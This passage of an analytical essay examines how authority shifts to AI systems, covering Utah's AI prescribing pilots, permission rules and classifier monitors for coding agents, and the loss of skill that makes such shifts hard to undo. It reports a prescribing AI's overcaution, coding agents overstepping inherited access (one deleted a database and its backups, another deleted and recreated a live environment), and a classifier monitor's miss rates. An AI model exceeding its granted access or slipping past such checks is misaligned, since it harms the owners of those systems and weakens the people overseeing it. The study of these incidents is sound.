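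The board's intervention did have effects. After its members and the state's pharmacy board raised concerns about particular drugs, the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and tightening the rules for several others. The office also told Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service that disclaimed liability for malpractice. The office and the board later set up a joint working group.

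### What the first results show

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that in the other 9 percent, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases, and in the end at least one doctor considered renewal appropriate for 97 percent of the AI's renewal recommendations.

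The AI passed the remaining 28 percent of cases to a doctor without recommending renewal. Doctors thought this was right in 69 percent of those cases and overly cautious in 31 percent.

For every 100 requests, the AI recommended about 72 renewals. The first doctor questioned six or seven of them, and the second doctor shared the concern in about two. The AI held back the other 28, including about nine that a doctor thought it could have renewed.

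The 97 percent figure is somewhat inflated because a second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had objected, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The state attributed the disagreements partly to ordinary differences between doctors. If that were the only cause, second doctors would have upheld about 9 percent of the objections, the rate at which first doctors objected in general, but they upheld about a third. Unless the second doctors were deferring to the first, some of the objections had probably identified real gaps in the AI's questions.

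The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. But they queried one recommendation in eleven, so they were evidently reading the cases, which a very high agreement rate would not have shown. Doctronic would have failed Legion's 98 percent threshold with either figure, and it could pass if its doctors asked fewer questions. A threshold like that needs an independent check on the reviewers, and the state has started an outside evaluation.

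The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that by around the third month, nobody had notified the office of a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit, but the office judged the risk to ordinary users to be low. It had no robust evidence of benefit because it planned to measure most outcomes in later phases. The state may therefore have to decide whether to relax review before it knows how much patients gain.

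### Tuning the system to approve more

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications in response to the overly cautious decisions. In its data sheet, the state welcomes overcaution in a new system but also aims to reduce it in the long term without compromising safety. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) quotes the data sheet and calls the results very reasonable.

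The results don't show that the AI can pick out the nine cases it needn't have held back, though patients would benefit if it could. Doctors thought it was right to hold back about 19 others in the same 100 requests, and simply loosening the threshold would let some of those through as well.

Tuning can also extend the AI's authority. If the AI went from renewing 72 percent of requests to renewing 81 percent, it would settle more cases on the same drug list and in the same phase. Doctronic's proposal provides for continuous improvement of the system, and the agreement doesn't require the count of 250 to restart after a change. Doctors could therefore review a cautious version of the AI in phase one, and their findings could then be used to let a less cautious version work without prior review. The office could prevent this by requiring new supervised cases whenever the company changes the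 threshold.

Matt Pavelle, the company's other co-founder, hopes to add more drugs to the list, such as diabetes medicines and injectable weight-loss drugs, once the system has proved safe. Adding them would at least require an amendment, so someone in government would have to consider it.

### From refills to first prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah added three more pilots (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design exercise and care plans for women who need pelvic floor therapy. Nolla Health's system goes further than Doctronic's because it assesses adults with acne and issues their first prescription. All three pilots could eventually operate without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026).

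Choosing a treatment for a new patient is a different kind of decision from continuing one a doctor has already chosen. To limit the risk, the state lets Nolla's AI prescribe only certain creams and gels. The AI must also turn away patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, and those with severe acne.

A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then prescribes by itself to 500 patients, with daily reviews after it prescribes, and doctors later check a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's schedule for this kind of pilot is stricter at first, with two independent doctors approving each prescription, but looser later, with weekly and then monthly reviews. To advance, a pilot must reach at least 95 percent agreement across hundreds of cases without missing any of its mandatory stopping rules.

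The evidence for this extension was again thin, but it was enough for the first stage, since a mistake with an acne cream is usually easy to reverse. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations, and outside dermatologists reviewed the design. Doctronic's results added little evidence because they came from a different company's system doing a different job. They may still have made officials more comfortable with AI prescribing in general, which is how Volokh's attitude-altering slopes work.

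The state had also learned from its first pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any amendment to Nolla's safety protocol and bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm that its AI's output causes. Outside evaluators approved by the office will vet new proposals. After a severe adverse event in a pilot of this kind, the company must pause the AI's independent prescribing and go back to having doctors review every case. This automatic return to rung 2 is valuable because nobody first has to convince others that it is needed.

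### The case for the programme

Many people in Utah can't easily see a doctor. The office's policy memo cites an estimate that 22 percent of the state's adults have no primary care provider, and Doctronic's proposal notes that all but five counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Patients who run out of refills may stop taking medicine they need. The memo also cites an estimate that links failure to take medication as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Trouble getting a refill causes only some of these deaths, so an AI could prevent only a fraction of them, but even a small fraction would be worth a trial.

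Doctors also give ordinary refills less attention than readers of the board's letter might assume. A covering doctor often works through a queue of requests with little review of each patient's recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already provide some emergency refills without a prescriber's authorisation. An AI that interviews the patient about side effects may be more careful than a doctor who spends a few seconds on a refill. Less real authority would therefore move from doctors to the AI than the change in the rules suggests.

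The office acknowledged that the comparison has limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and a doctor in an emergency department can examine her. Treating each existing shortcut as the new standard is also risky, because an emergency refill is an exception that keeps a patient supplied until she can reach her prescriber.

Few institutions have handled such extensions as openly as Utah. The state publishes its agreements, has released results that include the disagreements, and can end a pilot at any time for any reason. Doctronic's agreement was due to expire in October 2026 unless the office extended it. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, but doctors were still reviewing every order. Most of the known amendments have made the terms stricter. If the system does well in each group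 of drugs and outside evaluators confirm it, the move to phase two could be an example of earned trust.

### Who reviews the total

A year after it signed the first agreement, Utah had approved AI systems from at least five companies for long-term medication, psychiatric medication, acne and physical therapy. The agreements had gone from letting AI renew a doctor's prescription to letting it write the first one. Little authority had moved in practice yet, because the pilots start with doctors approving the AI's decisions and two of the newest pilots hadn't begun. But the agreements already set out how doctors would stop approving most of those decisions in advance.

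More extensions may follow. In *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the licensing board, Utah officials asked for help evaluating about 40 new pilot proposals. They also asked the board to consider long-term models, including one that would license AI much as states license physicians, with a "digital residency" under state monitoring.

The office has a careful procedure for each proposal, involving clinical experts, the licensing division and the board's working group. The closest thing to a test of the whole programme is the annual report to the legislature, which covers the agreements in force, the findings so far and any laws the office recommends. Legislators could use the report to review the agreements together, but they don't have to vote on them as a whole, and the published procedure sets no overall limit, such as a maximum share of the state's prescriptions that AI systems may issue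 without prior review. The office says that nothing is excluded forever, though riskier uses require more evidence.

Some problems could be found only by combining records from different pilots. A patient might renew an antidepressant through one company and a blood thinner through another, and some antidepressants increase the risk of bleeding. Each AI should detect the other drug if the patient mentions it or the prescription records are up to date. If neither does, each company's monthly report could show a reasonable refill.

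Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, that would let states license companies to diagnose, treat and prescribe through fully autonomous AI. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa. A pilot in Utah ends unless the office decides to extend it, but under the model bill, a company would receive a two-year provisional licence on its own sworn statement if the state did not decide within 90 days. An AI system could therefore gain the authority to prescribe without any official having approved it.

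## How permissions accumulate in software agents

Utah has to negotiate a public agreement before an AI system can prescribe medication there. But a programmer can extend the authority of a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on her computer, by pressing a key. She may do this several times a day and forget within days what she allowed. Coding agents provide unusually good data on how people give AI systems more authority, because they ask for permission often and the companies that make them can count the answers.

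### How an agent gets permission

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which it stops for the user to accept or reject most actions that would change a file, run a command or use the network. This puts the agent on rung 2 of the ladder. Anthropic's documentation shows the prompt that appears before the agent runs a project's tests. The user can answer "yes", answer "no", or answer "yes" and tell the agent not to ask again about commands that begin the same way.

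When a user tells Claude Code not to ask again, it saves a standing rule in a settings file and applies it to every later session in the same repository, the folder that holds a project's code and history. One click can save up to five rules if the agent has combined several commands. Permission to edit files, however, expires when the session ends.

Users can also write rules by hand to allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt. A small change to a rule can greatly widen what it allows. An asterisk stands for any text, so a rule allowing "git log *" lets the agent read a project's history, while "git *" lets it run every Git command, including those that rewrite that history. A rule that allows any command starting with "python" is broader still, because the agent can write a Python program to do almost anything. Teams can share a settings file, so a rule written by one programmer may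 apply to the whole team.

An agent can also gain authority without asking. In bypass mode it skips permission prompts, and Anthropic advises using this mode only on isolated machines where the agent can't do damage. OpenAI's agent, Codex, has a similar range of settings, from asking before any command outside a trusted set to never asking. Agents also often inherit the user's credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, so they can reach whatever the user can.

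Choosing "always allow" can be sensible, since it spares the user from approving the same test run forty times. But unlike a single approval, the rule it creates lasts until somebody deletes it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agents in commercial use, found that "always allow" options relieve fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do. Each rule extends the agent's permissions a little, and the user judges it only by whether she wants to see that prompt again, with no limit on the total.

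### What users allow as they gain experience

People give Claude Code more freedom the more they use it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the share was over 40 percent by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is the work it does before it next stops), compared with 5 percent for users with about ten sessions.

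Anthropic takes this to mean that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users watch the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That may be true, but interruptions are a weak measure of supervision. The most common reason for them, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17 percent came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more guidance. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says the same increase does not amount to much more intervention, which is fair, since the agent still finished about ten turns in eleven without interruption.

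The figures also don't follow the same people from their first session to their 750th. They cover only people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

Some of the trust was probably earned. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, although Anthropic had Claude judge which tasks succeeded. Mistakes are also usually repairable. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible.

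Later figures are harder to explain by trust alone. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. As of June, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had created their own rule allowing some kind of shell command, a typed instruction to the computer's operating system. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

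Most of these rules were very broad. Anthropic found that 5 percent of users allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had rules for programs like Python that amount to the same thing in practice. Many in the second group may have thought they were allowing only that program. Both figures seem to be shares of all active users. If so, nearly everyone who had made a rule had permitted almost anything.

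Other research suggests that people often make such rules to get rid of prompts. In a small study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" to dismiss prompts, and only three read them carefully. When participants were offered a standing rule with a boundary, such as a single folder, they chose it 3.5 times as often as they had chosen the unlimited version. How broadly people grant permission may therefore depend heavily on the options they are shown. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue.

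Approval prompts can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for instance by naming a script without showing what it would do. Because the reports include only cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

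### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Approving 97 percent of requests would be fine if that many deserved approval. To find out what users miss, Anthropic paid for an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did not run it, because only the text had changed.

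The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. When Anthropic ran the same commands past the classifier, a second AI model that checks the agent's actions, the classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two caught a command, and the rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
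|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the reviewer and the classifier had both checked every command, they would have caught 943, only six more than the classifier alone. So for commands like these, keeping such a reviewer would have added almost no protection.

The testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits research on automation bias, though testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others in ways besides fatigue. The testers also had less reason to be careful than most programmers, because the code wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose if the agent wrecked it.

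People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software experience supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which exceeded what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or blocked each action themselves, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some set standing rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The published results imply that people who reviewed each action blocked about 60 percent of the overreaching ones, compared with about 54 percent for the automated reviewer and 40 percent for standing rules.

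Participants mostly chose a rule that told the agent to ask them, and then approved what it asked. Their approvals were a bigger problem than the rules themselves. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133 and only 15 ran automatically.

The two experiments' results probably differ so much because there was something to catch far more often in Yan's. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day were overreaching, so an attentive person soon learned to look for them. Anthropic's testers might see dozens of harmless prompts before the single dangerous one. Ordinary coding is more like Anthropic's experiment, but Yan's suggests that people aren't hopeless reviewers when they see few prompts and a large share of them matter.

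### When software takes over the approving

Anthropic responded to weak review by having a classifier do most of it. In auto mode, it checks potentially risky actions before they run. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. If it blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

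Anthropic first offered auto mode mainly to people who were skipping permission prompts altogether. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that auto mode's classifier missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. The company considered this a substantial improvement on having no checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed each action carefully.

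In August 2026, Anthropic compared auto mode with typical users instead and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. In October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic's documentation now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive coding sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor on every plan.

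The August decision had more evidence behind it than most extensions get. Besides the experiment with testers, Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Outside testers also helped reduce the classifier's miss rate on deliberately difficult cases from 12 to 7 percent. The programmer Simon Willison found the case against constant prompts convincing, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he pointed out that the classifier still missed 11 percent of the testers' dangerous commands. He asked for more independent confirmation of its security.

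The switch itself transfers authority. Users keep the formal authority to decide, since they can return to manual mode or write rules that force a prompt. But when a user keeps the default, the classifier now settles most of the questions she used to answer. Part of that authority goes to Anthropic, which trains the classifier and wrote the more than twenty default rules about what it should block, although users can change them. OpenAI took a similar step in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer agent that can replace user approval in Codex, although the user remains the default reviewer there.

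At its first release, Anthropic compared the classifier with no review. By the August decision, it was comparing the classifier with people whose attention had worn down under constant prompts. The second comparison was a reasonable way to decide what would help those people next, but it doesn't show whether the classifier does better than a careful reviewer who sees only a few important requests. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

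Auto mode also takes some authority back from the agent. It suspends any standing rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, so the classifier now checks commands that had been running unchecked for almost half of users. Claude Code restores those rules as soon as the user leaves auto mode.

In the experiment that most supported the switch, each session contained one planted command that was clearly dangerous on its own. The experiment therefore didn't test whether testers or the classifier would notice a series of acceptable actions that added up to something the user would have refused, or whether anyone would notice that an agent's permissions had grown too broad over several months. The classifier should have some advantage within a session because it can read the earlier actions.

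A history of approvals can also mislead the classifier. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that the classifier had let through and found that in most cases it had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had approved something similar earlier. A hospital committee makes the same mistake when it extends an AI triage system to children because "we already use it for adults".

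### Plans get rejected more often than single actions

Claude Code can also write a plan for a whole task and ask the user to approve it before changing any code. Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of these plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. If people review larger proposals more carefully, an institution could improve its oversight by asking them to approve fewer, larger proposals.

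Users probably look harder at plans than at individual prompts. A plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve and how the steps fit together, so users can spot steps that are unnecessary or conflict with each other. They also see far fewer plans than prompts, and usually see them before the work begins, when it is easy to change direction.

Users may reject plans more often than prompts because a plan contains more to object to, so the percentages don't prove that they pay closer attention to plans. Suppose a user objects to 3 percent of prompts and 3 percent of the steps in plans, and rejects a plan if she objects to any of its steps. If her objections are independent, she will reject a 16-step plan with probability 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39 percent. She would then reject plans about thirteen times as often as prompts without giving any step more attention.

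Rejecting a plan also differs from rejecting a single permission prompt, because users press the plan's "No, keep planning" button when they want to improve a plan they broadly like. Many of them turned on plan mode because they wanted to discuss the task. A fair test would put the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a single permission prompt for others, then compare how many in each group caught it.

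Approving a plan can also extend the agent's authority. On Claude Code's approval screen, the usual first option accepts the plan and starts auto mode, while a second option accepts the plan but lets the user review each edit. A user who has studied the plan closely may give much less thought to this choice, even though it determines how much she will see of what the agent does next.

### Permissions that outlast their purpose

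A reviewer could approve every action correctly and still leave an agent with too much access. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege creep as a capability that stays reachable after the last step of a task that justified it. Creep can occur even if the agent never uses the capability.

To measure it, let *A*(*t*) be the set of permissions the agent can use at step *t*, and *P*(*t*) the set that the step requires. The agent's total exposure is the number of unneeded permissions at each step, added up over all the steps:

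Σ |*A*(*t*) \ *P*(*t*)|

where the backslash means "except for those in" and the vertical bars mean "the number of". Privilege creep is only part of this total. It counts a permission at step *t* if an earlier step needed it but neither the current step nor any later one does.

Yu and colleagues work through a task with three steps, in which an agent reads a file, changes a configuration and sends a message. Each step needs one permission, which we can call *r*, *c* and *m*. The agent could receive them in three ways:

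| Scheme | Step 1 (needs *r*) | Step 2 (needs *c*) | Step 3 (needs *m*) | Total exposure | Privilege creep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the start | *r, c, m* | *r, c, m* | *r, c, m* | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Added when needed, then kept | *r* | *r, c* | *r, c, m* | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Only for the current step | *r* | *c* | *m* | 0 | 0 |

Waiting until a permission is needed cuts total exposure from 6 to 3, because the agent no longer receives *c* and *m* early. But privilege creep stays at 3, because the agent still keeps *r* and *c* after their last use. A user who answers "don't ask again" to each new kind of command is following this second scheme, because she grants each permission when it is needed but never considers when it should end.

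Under the first two schemes, the agent also still has all three permissions when it finishes the task. After nine more tasks that each need three new permissions, it will have 30, although no step needed more than one. Somebody approved each of the 30 for a good reason, and a step test would never flag them.

In a larger simulation with 12 workflows, Yu and colleagues found the same pattern. Average exposure was 26 when the agent got every permission the task required at the start, 13 when it got permissions as needed, and 0 when each permission lasted for one step. Privilege creep was 13, 13 and 0, respectively. They also tested a small language model on a simulated email task and induced it to try to send a message the user hadn't approved. It sent the message in all nine runs where the earlier permission to send was still active, but in none of the three where that permission had lapsed.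 It completed its assigned work in every run.

The third scheme's perfect score depends on perfect knowledge of what each step needs, which the researchers could supply because they wrote the workflows themselves. A real agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody has the list in advance, and if a permission expires too early, people will again face the prompts they were trying to avoid. Yu and colleagues therefore present the scheme as an upper bound on what expiring permissions could achieve. Their results also don't show how common privilege creep is, or how often it leads to harm.

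The problem grows when an agent works for the same person over weeks or months. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) warns that a stored credential can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse. The paper reviews 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and finds that researchers had paid more attention to helping agents accumulate and retrieve that information than to controlling it or giving it up.

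### Authority that came with somebody else's access

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* found 44 cases of overextended authority among 695 publicly recorded incidents. In 16 of those cases the agent had little autonomy, and the usual result was that it disclosed information. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, went on returning content from stored copies of more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them.

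These counts come from incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so they don't measure how often agents overstep. An agent that keeps access for a year and never misuses it won't appear in any incident database.

A credential can also carry more authority than the person issuing it realises. In another of the incidents, a company's coding agent used an access token during a routine job that somebody had issued for managing internet domains. The token also gave control over the company's live systems, so nobody had to approve an extension of the agent's permissions before it deleted the main database and its backups in about nine seconds.

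In the best-known case, from December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division assigned Kiro, the company's coding agent, to fix a bug. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, which relies on press reports, Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person approval that such changes normally required. It then decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and a service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

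Amazon disputes much of this. It says user error, specifically a misconfigured role, caused the interruption, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It describes the event as extremely limited, saying it affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer enquiries. Amazon also says the *Financial Times*' claim that a second event affected its cloud division is entirely false.

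The accounts also conflict over the safeguards. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator and were not subject to mandatory peer review. Amazon confirms that it later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. If review was not mandatory before, Kiro was working without that control rather than bypassing it.

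Amazon is probably right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage, but a company that gives an engineer broad access relies on her to hesitate before deleting a live system. When an agent works with her access, it gets authority that the company gave her because it trusted her judgment. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that Amazon's leaders wanted 80 percent of developers to use the tool every week, so other engineers were presumably under pressure to give it their access too.

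Kiro's case is weaker evidence that authority grows through a long series of extensions, because the agent seems to have gained the engineer's authority all at once. It does show that inheriting a person's permissions can give an agent more authority in a moment than months of "don't ask again" approvals. A review of the rules written for Kiro might not have revealed this access, because it belonged to the engineer's role.

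## Whether authority can be taken back

Most of the institutions described so far kept the right to withdraw their approval. Utah can end any of its AI prescribing pilots, a programmer can delete a standing rule, and the hypothetical hospital could cancel its triage contract. The programmer can do this easily, because deleting the rule immediately restores the old prompts. But the hospital would still have to triage patients the next morning. If its staff can no longer do that well, the hospital has kept the formal authority to revoke the system's role but lost most of the real authority.

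### How the way back disappears

People lose skills they don't use. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes this problem in plants where computers run the process and people stay on for emergencies. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may handle the controls like a beginner. He also doesn't know enough about what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over in an emergency has to act before he can do that. He probably also needs more skill than usual, because something has gone wrong.

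The next generation may never acquire the skill. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually. The hospital's nurses had sorted patients for years before the first extension, but a nurse who joined after the fifth has sorted very few. Classroom teaching won't make up for this, because the skill develops through practice and feedback. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or time on a simulator. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training, but a good record makes that spending look unnecessary.

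An institution can also lose staff without deciding to cut them. Suppose the hospital has 30 triage nurses, a tenth of them leave each year, and managers don't replace them because the system has taken over much of the work. About 22 remain after three years and 16 after six. Getting back to 30 takes more than hiring 14 people, because new nurses need experienced ones to train them.

Meanwhile, other departments reorganize their work around the system. The X-ray department may schedule its staff from the system's forecasts, and the front desk may stop writing down details that only triage nurses used to read. These changes are sensible, and the committee never sees them because they don't extend the system's authority. But if the hospital switches the system off, the nurses will get incomplete notes and the X-ray department will lose its forecasts.

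Growth in volume can make authority almost impossible to take back. The insurer's four claims examiners now have 6,000 claims a week. Spending 24 minutes on each, as they did at the start, would take 2,400 hours a week, or 60 examiners, so the insurer is 56 people short even if the original four have lost none of their skill.

Finally, the vendor may hold knowledge that the hospital needs, such as why the system treats chest pain differently in young patients or which errors the last update fixed. If the hospital cancels the contract, it keeps its patients' records but may lose the reasons behind thousands of past decisions. It also has little power to resist a price rise, since both sides know it can't easily leave.

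### The cost of a step that cannot be undone

Economists have a way to value the ability to reverse a decision. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop wild land when nobody is sure how much it is worth undeveloped. If development is irreversible and people will know more later, leaving the land alone has extra value because it lets them decide with better information. This holds even for people who don't mind risk. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

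Suppose the hospital could save $300,000 this year by closing its night triage desk. There is an 80 percent chance that the system will keep working well at night, in which case the closure will save another $1 million in later years. There is a 20 percent chance that it won't, in which case the hospital will lose $2 million while it rebuilds the desk. If the hospital kept the desk open for another year, it would learn whether the system keeps working well.

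| Plan | This year | Later, if the system works well (80%) | Later, if it doesn't (20%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the desk now | +$300,000 | +$1,000,000 | −$2,000,000 | +$700,000 |
| Wait a year, then decide | $0 | +$1,000,000 | $0 | +$800,000 |
| Close now, but able to reopen quickly for $250,000 | +$300,000 | +$1,000,000 | −$250,000 | +$1,050,000 |

A step test that compared closing the desk with leaving it open would show an expected gain of $700,000 from closing, and the committee would approve. But waiting is worth $100,000 more, because closing now saves the hospital $300,000 this year and gives up an option worth $400,000, which is a 20 percent chance of avoiding a $2 million loss. The request could list every direct effect correctly and still leave out the value of that option.

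The last row shows that being able to reverse a decision cheaply can justify making it sooner. If the hospital could reopen the desk quickly for $250,000, it should close it now.

If failures at night were too rare to show up within a year, the hospital would learn nothing by waiting and would forgo $300,000. Waiting also wouldn't reveal whether the vendor will raise its price once the desk is gone. The hospital needs a price guarantee in the contract to cover that risk.

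### Whether doctors lose skills when they use AI

There is little direct evidence that clinicians lose skills by working with AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that measured it.

That study was Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues' *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared the doctors' unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before the tool arrived with those in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence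 interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The days with AI were chosen at random, but only in the second period, so the main comparison is an ordinary before-and-after one. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

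Some other measures didn't fall. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which summarises the published objections, describes this as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

In the same study, doctors using the AI tool found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before the tool was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may look better in trials than it is, because doctors who get used to it do worse without it. But a change in the patients or the workload could have lowered the later detection rates both with and without AI. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. The researchers suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI, and if so, they may recover faster than if they had lost skill.

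Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested how doctors perform after an AI tool is taken away. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

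| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI than before it. This is reassuring, but the trial wasn't randomised, and the less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 percent. The AI hadn't helped them find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much.

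Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss may be temporary. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline over three years at a Japanese centre that had AI in half its rooms. But the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

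The randomised evidence comes from outside medicine. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 585 people solved fraction problems, about half of them with AI help at first. After the researchers removed the help, those who'd had it solved 71 percent of the last three problems, less than those who had never had it. The experiment shows that AI help can hurt later performance without it, though a short exercise with fractions can't show what happens to doctors with decades of practice.

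Institutions may also not notice that their staff have lost skills while the system is running. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did better with it than they later did alone. A hospital that measures its nurses' performance only with the system on could overestimate what they can do without it. This is one reason to hold exercises with the system off.

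On this evidence, lost skill is a less certain obstacle than the others, at least for experienced people over months or a few years. None of these studies shows what happens to doctors who have worked with AI since they began training.

### Three reversals in the autumn of 2026

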